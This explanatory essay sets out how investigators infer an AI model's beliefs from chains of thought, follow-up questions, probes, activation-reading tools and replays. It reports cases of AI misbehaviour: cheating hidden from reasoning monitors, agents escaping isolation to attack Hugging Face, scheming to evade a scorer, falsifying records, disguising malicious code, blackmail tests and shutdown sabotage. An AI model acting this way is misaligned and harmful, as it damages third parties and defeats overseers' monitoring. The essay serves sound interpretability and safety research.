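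Developers continue to rely on written reasoning, with some unease. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that this advantage may not survive different training procedures, different data or larger systems. In connection with research on whether models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI has also said that it finds current reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but that this may change.

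Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence of what it believed. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought stated an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning. If it did, a chain of thought that states no bad intention may only show that training changed what the model wrote.

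Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it also found that chains of thought can be misleading. It ran new chain-of-thought monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, and they missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

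This suggests giving more weight to some statements than to others. If the chatbot wrote "this makes 8 g, which is too much" and then recommended the dose, that would be hard to explain unless the model had at least registered the danger. If it wrote "the user has probably stopped taking the paracetamol", it could have been honestly mistaken, or it could have been giving a convenient reason to do what the user asked. An investigator would need more evidence to tell which.

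### Can a model report on its own states?

Investigators who ask a model a follow-up question assume that it can tell what went on inside itself. A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that it may not be able to. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, and had separately learned to do the sum.

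In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether models can notice changes to their own activations. He first recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that researchers might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. To answer correctly, the model had to report something that appeared nowhere in the text. Claude Opus 4.1 did best. At the most effective settings, it detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported a planted thought when there wasn't one.

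A second experiment in the same paper is closer to what investigators do. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for bread to the model's processing of the earlier text, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal activity, which is some evidence of introspection. But the check could give the wrong answer, and the made-up reason would have sounded as sincere to an investigator as a true one.

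Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the planted-thought experiment later in 2025 on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also got a success rate of 20%. Performance collapsed when they turned the task into a multiple-choice question or asked in a different way whether a thought was present. The model could still identify how strong the added pattern was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

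At best, these experiments show that a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on its internal states, and that an investigator can't assume they do in a particular case. None of the experiments asked a model what it had believed about the world an hour earlier.

### Asking questions afterwards

Investigators can ask a model a follow-up question by cutting a stored transcript at a chosen point, adding a message from a person and having the model answer. Anthropic describes this as simulating what would have happened if someone had interrupted the model during its task. Investigators can ask the same question at many points to see how the answers change, and many times at each point.

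A model's account of what it believed depends heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a pointed one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?" One likely reason is that the pointed question mentions a possibility the model may not have been considering. Another is that it suggests the person asking has a reason to be concerned, and models trained to please people may adjust their answers to fit. The expected audience can matter too. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when researchers described the question as a private note.

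An investigator can measure some of these effects. In the paracetamol case, the questions might range from "What are you doing?" to "Is the user already taking this drug?", each asked many times. As in tests of stored knowledge, the investigator should also ask the same questions in conversations where the right answer is no, such as one where the user takes ibuprofen. Anthropic mostly used other language models to sort answers like these, and it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

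Investigators will find it harder to tell whether an answer reports an earlier state or is a new inference. A model without a separate memory has no record of what happened except the context. When asked "Did you realise that this was the same drug?", it can read the exchange, notice the two names and write "Yes, I should have caught that". A pharmacist reading the transcript for the first time could also work out that the two names refer to the same drug. The answer would then show that the model can make the connection when a question draws attention to the names, but not whether it had done so before giving the advice.

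The model has one advantage over the pharmacist. When the same version processes the same text again, it produces essentially the same activations for the earlier words and can use them in its answer, as the experiment with "bread" suggests. It loses some or all of that advantage if the product has deleted the chain of thought or the investigator is using a newer version.

Investigators can test a model's answer about what it believed by giving the transcript to a different model, or to the same model as someone else's conversation, and asking the same question. If the other responses match the original answer, that answer may be only an interpretation of the text. If the original answer includes something that could not be worked out from the transcript, and other evidence confirms it, there is a stronger case that the model was reporting a real belief. Asking the original model whether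 it is sure is less useful, because the second question can influence the answer as easily as the first. Some of Claude Mythos 5's follow-up answers contradicted each other, so they could not all have been honest reports of one belief.

### What the OpenAI agents wrote while attacking Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed study of their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

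OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The benchmark's developers estimate that the task is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

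The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, most of which were fragments of files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Wijk and colleagues ran automated classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether the agents recognised that they were out of bounds. The agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was not intended, and the investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

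This is unusually good evidence that those agents had recognised the limit. They stated it in their own words at the time, and it counted against what they went on to do, so it is hard to dismiss as an excuse. They also don't seem to have been writing for a reader. Many agents wanted the records of their actions to look innocent to the automated scorer, but a search found none trying to disguise their chains of thought for the same purpose. However, the sample is small, so it does not establish that all 700 agents recognised that they were out of bounds. It is also evidence only of the specific belief the agents expressed. An agent that knew the attack was "outside intended scope" may not have thought of it as a crime.

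One agent refused to take part. In the investigators' paraphrase, it worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Other agents rejected only some actions. One had a key that could restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using, and decided against doing so because of the ethical risk, but continued to use credentials it had no right to. When another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, an agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). That agent used the same name as the one that had found working Hugging Face credentials and devised the first successful way of extracting files from the company's servers.

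These refusals make it harder to argue that the agents had no way of telling what was allowed. They don't show what a particular agent had in mind if it joined the attack without commenting on it.

The transcripts also give stronger evidence for one false belief than for most. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrote that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the text in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a check. The agents spent days on elaborate schemes to get past it, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information about it. This behaviour is hard to explain unless they believed the check existed, in a sense of belief that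 Dennett or Schwitzgebel would accept. Without it, their written reasoning would be much weaker evidence of that belief.

The investigators could conclude less where the agents wrote little. They found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. They also found few signs that agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. In one of the clearer cases, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as temporary diagnostics. This case also shows how little a model's statements to outsiders can reveal about what it believes. The investigators caution that stronger examples may exist, and the experiments with hints are another reason not to conclude too much from what agents left unwritten.

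Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They had far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. Agents had also falsified some of the records in at least 96 of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests, though the investigators may have missed subtler cases.

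OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, agreed with the investigators on the seven questions they would answer, and could redact confidential information. It allowed the investigators to publish only thirty excerpts of original reasoning, so many of the quotations in the report are paraphrases. The missing original wording matters when a finding depends on how an agent described what it was doing. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

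The investigators also could not ask follow-up questions of the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

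## Can beliefs be read from a model's internal activity?

If the health chatbot wrote nothing about drug names before it recommended acetaminophen, we couldn't tell from its words whether it had registered that the user was already taking the same drug. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A large model computes thousands of them for every token at every layer. Nobody can understand these numbers just by reading them, so researchers have built tools that turn them into a score, a list of words or a paragraph of description.

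### How a linear probe works

The simplest of these tools is the linear probe, a classifier that receives some of the model's activations but not the text that produced them. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to looking at a brain scan of someone considering a claim and inferring whether they believe it.

Researchers build a probe for truth in four steps:

1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
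2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often those for the last token. Call this list of numbers h.
3. They look for a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation, and a constant, b, that together give true statements high scores and false statements low ones.
4. They record h for a new statement and calculate its score.

The formula for the score is:

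p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

In this invented example, each statement has only two activations:

| Statement | h | w · h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | (4, 1) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Ice is frozen water (true) | (2, 3) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
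| Penguins can fly (false) | (1, 0) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| The Moon is larger than the Earth (false) | (1, 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones average (1, 1). One simple way to choose w is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives (2, 1). Setting b to −5.5 makes the total zero at the midpoint between the two averages. If the model's activations for "Acetaminophen is paracetamol" are (3, 1), the total is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 5.5 = 1.5. That makes p about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

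The 0.82 depends on where the statement falls along a direction that happened to separate four other statements, and is not the model's own confidence. That direction may have little to do with truth. For example, the two true statements may have been more common in the training data. A real probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit almost any labeling of a small set of statements. Researchers therefore test a probe on statements they didn't use to fit it.

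### Do truth probes detect truth?

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using language models' activations. The statements covered subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. When tested on a subject left out of its training, the classifier was right 71–83% of the time on average, depending on the model. The title of their paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, overstates this result, because a classifier that detects false statements does not necessarily detect when a model is asserting something it takes to be false.

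A classifier like this learns from people's labels, so it may learn what people think is true. Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in 2022. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a direction in which the two scores behaved like the probabilities of a claim and its denial. They did this by minimising:

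loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The part in brackets penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The other part penalises indecision, because a probe could otherwise get a loss of zero by scoring everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

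Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and reported the failures on sentences containing "not". They also objected that a probe for popular opinion could have a low loss under Burns and colleagues' method, because negating a claim usually reverses popular opinion about it as well as its truth.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property of a question. For example, a probe could score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 when the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two scores always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe ignores whether the answer is correct.

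This happened in their experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", to the end of each prompt, the method often separated the prompts by that word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often picked up her opinion instead of the right answer. Similarly, if the health chatbot had read a leaflet that wrongly listed paracetamol and acetaminophen as different drugs, a probe might detect the leaflet's claim rather than what the chatbot accepted.

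Other researchers have had more success. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simple, unambiguous statements and found that large enough models separated true ones from false ones along a straight line. A probe trained on one subject often worked on another. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the trouble with negated statements. They found one direction that separated true statements from false ones in general, and another along which the separation reversed when the statements were negated.

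Suppose being true adds 2 along the general direction. Along the other direction, it adds 3 for ordinary statements and subtracts 3 for negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary statements would learn to add the two values. It would give a true ordinary statement 5 and a true negated statement −1, so it would classify the negated one as false. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on both kinds of statement and reached 94% accuracy.

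In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built probes to detect deceptive replies by Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. The researchers still did not consider such probes a robust defence.

These results make it unlikely that truth probes detect only accidents of wording, but they don't establish that a probe measures what a model believes. The experiments with planted claims and historical characters are evidence against this, because probe readings poorly predicted which statements the model would defend. An investigator could reasonably use a probe that had passed tests on negated sentences, unfamiliar subjects and realistic conversations, but would still have to find out whether the model used what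 the probe detected.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

A probe may decode a fact from a model's activations even though that fact had no effect on the model's answer. Similarly, an expert might be able to tell from a handwritten prescription that the doctor is left-handed, but the pharmacist who fills it makes no use of that information.

Some of the information a probe appears to find in a model may come from the probe's own training. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words arbitrary labels and trained probes to predict them. Complex probes often did well, even though the model had never learned those labels. They recommended reporting how much better a probe does on the real task than on the one with arbitrary labels.

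Researchers test whether a model uses information by altering its activations, as in the umbrella example. In the example with two activations per statement, "Acetaminophen is paracetamol" had the activations (3, 1). Subtracting (2, 1), the difference between the true and false averages, gives (1, 0), the same activations as "Penguins can fly". If the chatbot had been warning users not to combine the two and stopped after this change, that would be evidence that the warning depended on this information.

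Researchers can also remove a direction altogether, which they call ablation. They subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w = (3, 1) − (7/5)(2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4)

Multiplying the new activations by the weights gives 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0. The probe gives every statement treated this way the same score. If the model still distinguishes true statements from false ones, it must be using something other than what the probe measures.

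Marks and Tegmark used changes of this kind to make models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They also compared ways of choosing the weights. Subtracting averages, as in the example, classified statements about as well as a standard fitting method, but the resulting direction had more influence on the models' outputs. So two probes can be almost equally accurate even when only one identifies a direction that has much effect on what the model outputs.

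In these experiments, a large change to the activations can disrupt the model in general, so researchers should compare its effect with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction and check that the model still writes sensibly. If the change doesn't affect the output, the result is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

### Does a model represent that it is being tested?

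Developers often test a model's conduct in staged situations, for example by giving it an opportunity to blackmail someone. If the model recognises that the situation is staged, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. Investigators of real incidents face the reverse problem, because the model may have mistaken a real situation for a test.

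In 2025, Jord Nguyen and colleagues showed that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. But test prompts also tend to differ in style, so a probe might succeed without detecting any belief about being tested. Experiments that change the activations are more informative. Anthropic reported some in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the new model's abilities and safety tests. When researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, it sometimes behaved worse.

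In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a more detailed experiment with the same model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation would make a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They first measured how small changes to the activations at a given layer affected the model's final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This produced a table of numbers, J, for each layer. They could then convert any activation at that layer into scores for words:

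lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the part of the model that normally turns the final layer's activations into a score for every possible token, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the model is generally ready to say, whether or not it says them on this occasion. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed one of its research teams. The model's reply didn't mention the results, but the words at the top of the lens's list included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". (A prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model.)

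In the blackmail experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers from a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared near the top of the list while the model was still reading. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and similar words, such as "scenario" and "simulation", and ran each of six versions of the story 30 times:

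| | Unaltered model | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

This is good evidence that the model used the information, since removing it changed what the model did. It doesn't mean that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test, since in the other 167 runs it didn't attempt blackmail even without those words, and it often reasoned that blackmail was wrong whatever its own situation. The removal may also have affected more than the belief about being tested, because the list of words included "sham" and "dummy". The altered model may have been less able to think of anything as fake, including a forged email that somebody had really sent.

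The Jacobian lens has a more basic limitation for studying belief because it gives only a list of single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Similarly, "fake" doesn't show what the model took to be fake, or whether it believed this, doubted it or was only considering it. Chalmers wanted a thought log to record those distinctions. The lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists from other layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that the lens shows which concepts are present but little about how the model computes them.

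A second LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, describes an attempt to reproduce the method on a much older and smaller model. The result may be weak evidence about whether the method works on Claude, but the post warns that a lens can score well simply by listing common tokens such as commas. One version of the Jacobian lens appeared to beat an older method on 7 of 11 layers, but the testers then noticed that only nine different tokens, all of them filler, appeared at the top of its lists across all the prompts.

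### Describing activations in words

Anthropic used two other tools when it studied its models' attacks on real computer systems. For one of them, the template lens, researchers choose a word, such as "probably", and average the model's activations just before that word across a large body of text to make a template. They then measure how closely an activation from the transcript resembles the template. A close match suggests that the model was in a state like the one that usually leads to "probably", even if it wrote something else.

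However, the activations that come before "probably" presumably also reflect grammar and style, so a sentence with the right structure could match the template even if the model represents no doubt. The template for "real" will come partly from phrases such as "real estate". The template lens also scores only one word at a time, so a high score for "real" doesn't show what the model represented as real.

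The other tool, the natural language autoencoder, writes whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They make two copies of the model that they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. It is a bit like describing a painting over the phone to another painter and then comparing the copy with the original. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation, h, and the reconstruction, ĥ:

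loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the autoencoder accounts for 1 − 3/10, or 70%, of the variation. Their autoencoder accounted for 60–80%.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, so there was little sign of one.

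The descriptions have led researchers to facts they could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

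They also used descriptions to test whether a model was using a piece of information. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's descriptions and converted the original and edited versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two sets to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change, and it never gave anything other than a number. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

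The autoencoder's main weakness is that its descriptions contain invented details. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about a passage's general theme than about names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They found this by checking the claims against the passage. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" in the same way, so the error rate for claims about a model's thinking is unknown.

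The copy that writes the descriptions is also a capable language model, so it may add inferences of its own. In the paracetamol case, the activation might contain both drug names even if the chatbot had not connected them. The copy has learned the same facts about drugs as the chatbot, so it might infer that the two names mean one drug and write "duplicate medicine". The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the chatbot had made the connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this sort of error is less likely than with a follow-up question, because the copy receives a single activation and not the whole conversation, but they call that speculation.

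It is also risky to conclude anything from what the descriptions leave out. In a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the objective, but those for a later layer didn't. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes around 500 tokens about every activation. Running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so investigators of a long incident have to choose which parts to examine and could miss important ones.

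When the template lens and the autoencoder point to similar concepts, Anthropic treats the agreement as meaningful evidence. Agreement makes it less likely that one tool has malfunctioned. But both tools read the same activations, and those activations will probably contain the concept of reality whenever the text discusses whether something is real, regardless of what the model believes.

### Comparing a signal with control text

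All these tools sometimes give a signal when nothing relevant is happening, so researchers need to know how often the same signal appears in comparable text. Anthropic found that the template lens gave raised readings for words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Claude Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The finding to explain is therefore the difference of 3.4 percentage points, and the 11.6% figure alone would overstate any hidden doubt.

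Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript if the autoencoder's description of any of them referred to a test. As a control, they applied this measure to 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work at Anthropic and counted 2 (4%). Both were conversations about designing tests, so the descriptions probably reflected the subject of the conversation rather than a belief by the model that it was being tested. The rate was above 5% for 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said that it was being tested.

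As another control, the researchers included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's rules. Safety tests often involve harmful requests, so if they had compared the tests only with polite conversations, the autoencoder might have seemed to detect a test when it was really responding to the harmful subject. The rates were low for both ordinary and flagged use.

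They also changed how much a situation looked like a test. In one case, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Across 11 sets of tests, the more realistic versions produced the same number of signals or fewer, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers shifted the model's activations directly towards or away from the idea of being tested, the signals rose and fell as expected in all six sets they tried.

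These results support the view that the autoencoder detects something related to evaluation awareness, but the percentages depend heavily on the method of counting. If each token independently had a 1% chance of producing a false signal, checking 50 tokens would produce at least one false signal in about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99^50), compared with 1% if only one token were checked. The method can also miss a belief that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected evaluation awareness less often than the model stated it, apparently because the 50 random tokens rarely fell where the model discussed being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model was 20% confident that it was in a test.

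An investigator of the paracetamol case would need controls that separate several explanations. Suppose the investigator reruns the conversation 100 times and the autoencoder's descriptions mention a double dose in 12 runs. The obvious control is the same conversation with ibuprofen in place of the user's paracetamol. If the descriptions still mention a double dose in 11 of 100 runs, the signal is almost worthless, but if they do so in only one, the signal has something to do with the two names. A further control could keep both names but have the user ask about acetaminophen for a neighbour who takes nothing else. Nobody would take a double dose in that conversation, so if the signal still appeared in about 12 runs, the tool would most likely be responding to the two names appearing together.

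## What do replays with altered evidence show?

If the health chatbot gave no warning because the user wrote "paracetamol", it should be more likely to give one when the user writes "acetaminophen". An investigator with access to the model can test this by changing the word and running the conversation again, which researchers call resampling. The test doesn't require the model to describe itself honestly or anyone to interpret its activations.

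The method is a simple experiment:

1. Choose a point in the stored transcript. The text before it stays, and the model writes everything after it again.
2. Run the model many times from that point without changing anything. These runs are the baseline, which shows how much the model's behaviour varies by chance.
3. Change one piece of evidence in the earlier text and run the model as many times again.
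4. Compare what the model says and what it does in the two sets of runs.

The point from which a replay restarts matters because a model may settle on an action well before it finishes reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Typically, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated a choice in words, its preference had almost always settled before then, by a median of 523 tokens. So if an investigator edits the user's message but keeps the chatbot's original reasoning and reruns only the final answer, the edit may make no difference. In the paracetamol case, it would be better to restart directly after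 the user's message.

### A worked example

Suppose the operator's instructions list acetaminophen among the products the chatbot may recommend. The investigator runs the model 100 times with the user's original message and 100 times with "acetaminophen" in place of "paracetamol". The investigator counts a warning when the chatbot tells the user that they already take the daily maximum of the drug. In this invented example, the chatbot warns the user in 12 of the "paracetamol" runs and 93 of the "acetaminophen" runs.

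The difference is 81 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the investigator repeated the experiment, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.93 × 0.07/100) ≈ 0.041

The 95% interval is 0.81 ± 1.96 × 0.041, or about 73 to 89 percentage points. With only 25 runs of each version and the same proportions, the interval would be twice as wide.

This interval covers only chance variation between runs of one conversation. Another user might describe the same problem differently and get a warning. Anthropic noticed a similar limit with its follow-up questions. Answers sampled at the same points in a transcript were so similar that collecting more of them would hardly have improved the precision. The investigator should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat the runs, as in the tests of stored knowledge.

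The result counts against the explanation that the chatbot recognised the danger and disregarded it. When the names matched, the chatbot nearly always applied the limit and warned the user, so it was generally willing to give unwelcome advice. A chatbot that put pleasing the user first would have had the same reason to stay silent in both versions. The chatbot could still have disregarded a danger it recognised, but only on the more complicated explanation that it recognised the overlap and used the different name as an excuse.

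The other three explanations all predict this result. The chatbot may have lacked the fact that the two names mean one drug, stored the fact without using it, or believed that they were different drugs. To help separate these explanations, the investigator could add an instruction to list all the names of each medicine before recommending it, which gives no information about paracetamol. If warnings then rise to 90 in 100, the chatbot had probably stored the fact and failed to use it. If the chatbot lists the two names as separate drugs and says that each has its own limit, a false belief is more likely.

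The investigator should also check that the mismatch between the names caused the difference. "Acetaminophen" suggests an American user, and the chatbot may have learned to be more careful with that name because American labels carry prominent warnings. To test this, the investigator could restore "paracetamol" in the user's message and use it in the operator's product list too. If the chatbot warns in about 90 runs, the mismatch was the problem. If it warns in only 15, the American name was making the chatbot cautious, and the investigator needs a different explanation.

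### When statements and actions come apart

A replay can measure a model's stated belief as well as its action. For the chatbot, the statement might be a line in its chain of thought, such as "the user is already at the limit", and the action is the dose it recommends. For an agent, the action is the command it sends. Changing the evidence can have four outcomes:

| Stated belief | Action | Readings that fit |
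|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model acted on the belief, or the edit affected the statement and the action separately, perhaps by making the whole exchange sound more serious. |
| Changes | Same | The model registered the fact but was indifferent to it, had another sufficient reason to act, had already settled on the action, or failed to connect the fact with what it was doing. |
| Same | Changes | The model used the fact without mentioning it, or the edit changed something else, such as how easy the action was. |
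| Same | Same | The model overlooked the edit, disbelieved it, or noticed it and was indifferent without saying so. The new evidence may also have been too weak to outweigh the rest of the context. |

If altering the evidence changes what the model says but not what it does, the investigator should be wary of explaining the action by the belief. The model may have believed what it wrote, but it would have done the same thing without that belief. Anthropic found this pattern when it replayed one of its own incidents.

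Indifference isn't the only explanation for it, though. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their model chose a direction even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked the way. The model had nothing to gain by walking into a wall, so it more likely failed to turn the information into a suitable action. An investigator can check for this failure by reminding the model of the fact immediately before it acts. If the reminder changes the action, the model had probably failed to connect the fact to its choice. If the model repeats the fact and still takes the same action, it looks more indifferent.

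If neither the statement nor the action changes, the investigator first needs to check that the edit could have changed them, for instance by trying a blunter one. A pharmacist's note saying "this patient must not take any more acetaminophen" should produce a warning in almost every run. If it doesn't, the chatbot may not be reading that part of the context at all, and the failure of a subtler edit is little evidence of what it believed.

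### Models that appeared to resist shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems, possibly to preserve themselves. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind tested that explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* by changing what the models had been told.

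In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command repeatedly to get each problem and then submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it received a message that the next request would shut it down. If it obeyed, it could not submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request straight away, so even a brief look at the files counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

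| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message might appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clarification that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same clarification, plus a statement that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

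A drive to survive should have made the model resist most when it faced replacement, and should not have disappeared once the maths was finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been trying to finish the maths and were unsure which instruction took priority.

Gemini's reasoning supports this. In 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This rose to 89% in the non-compliant runs with advance notice, though there were fewer of them. In those runs, the model may have known it had been told to allow shutdown without believing that its user really wanted it to stop.

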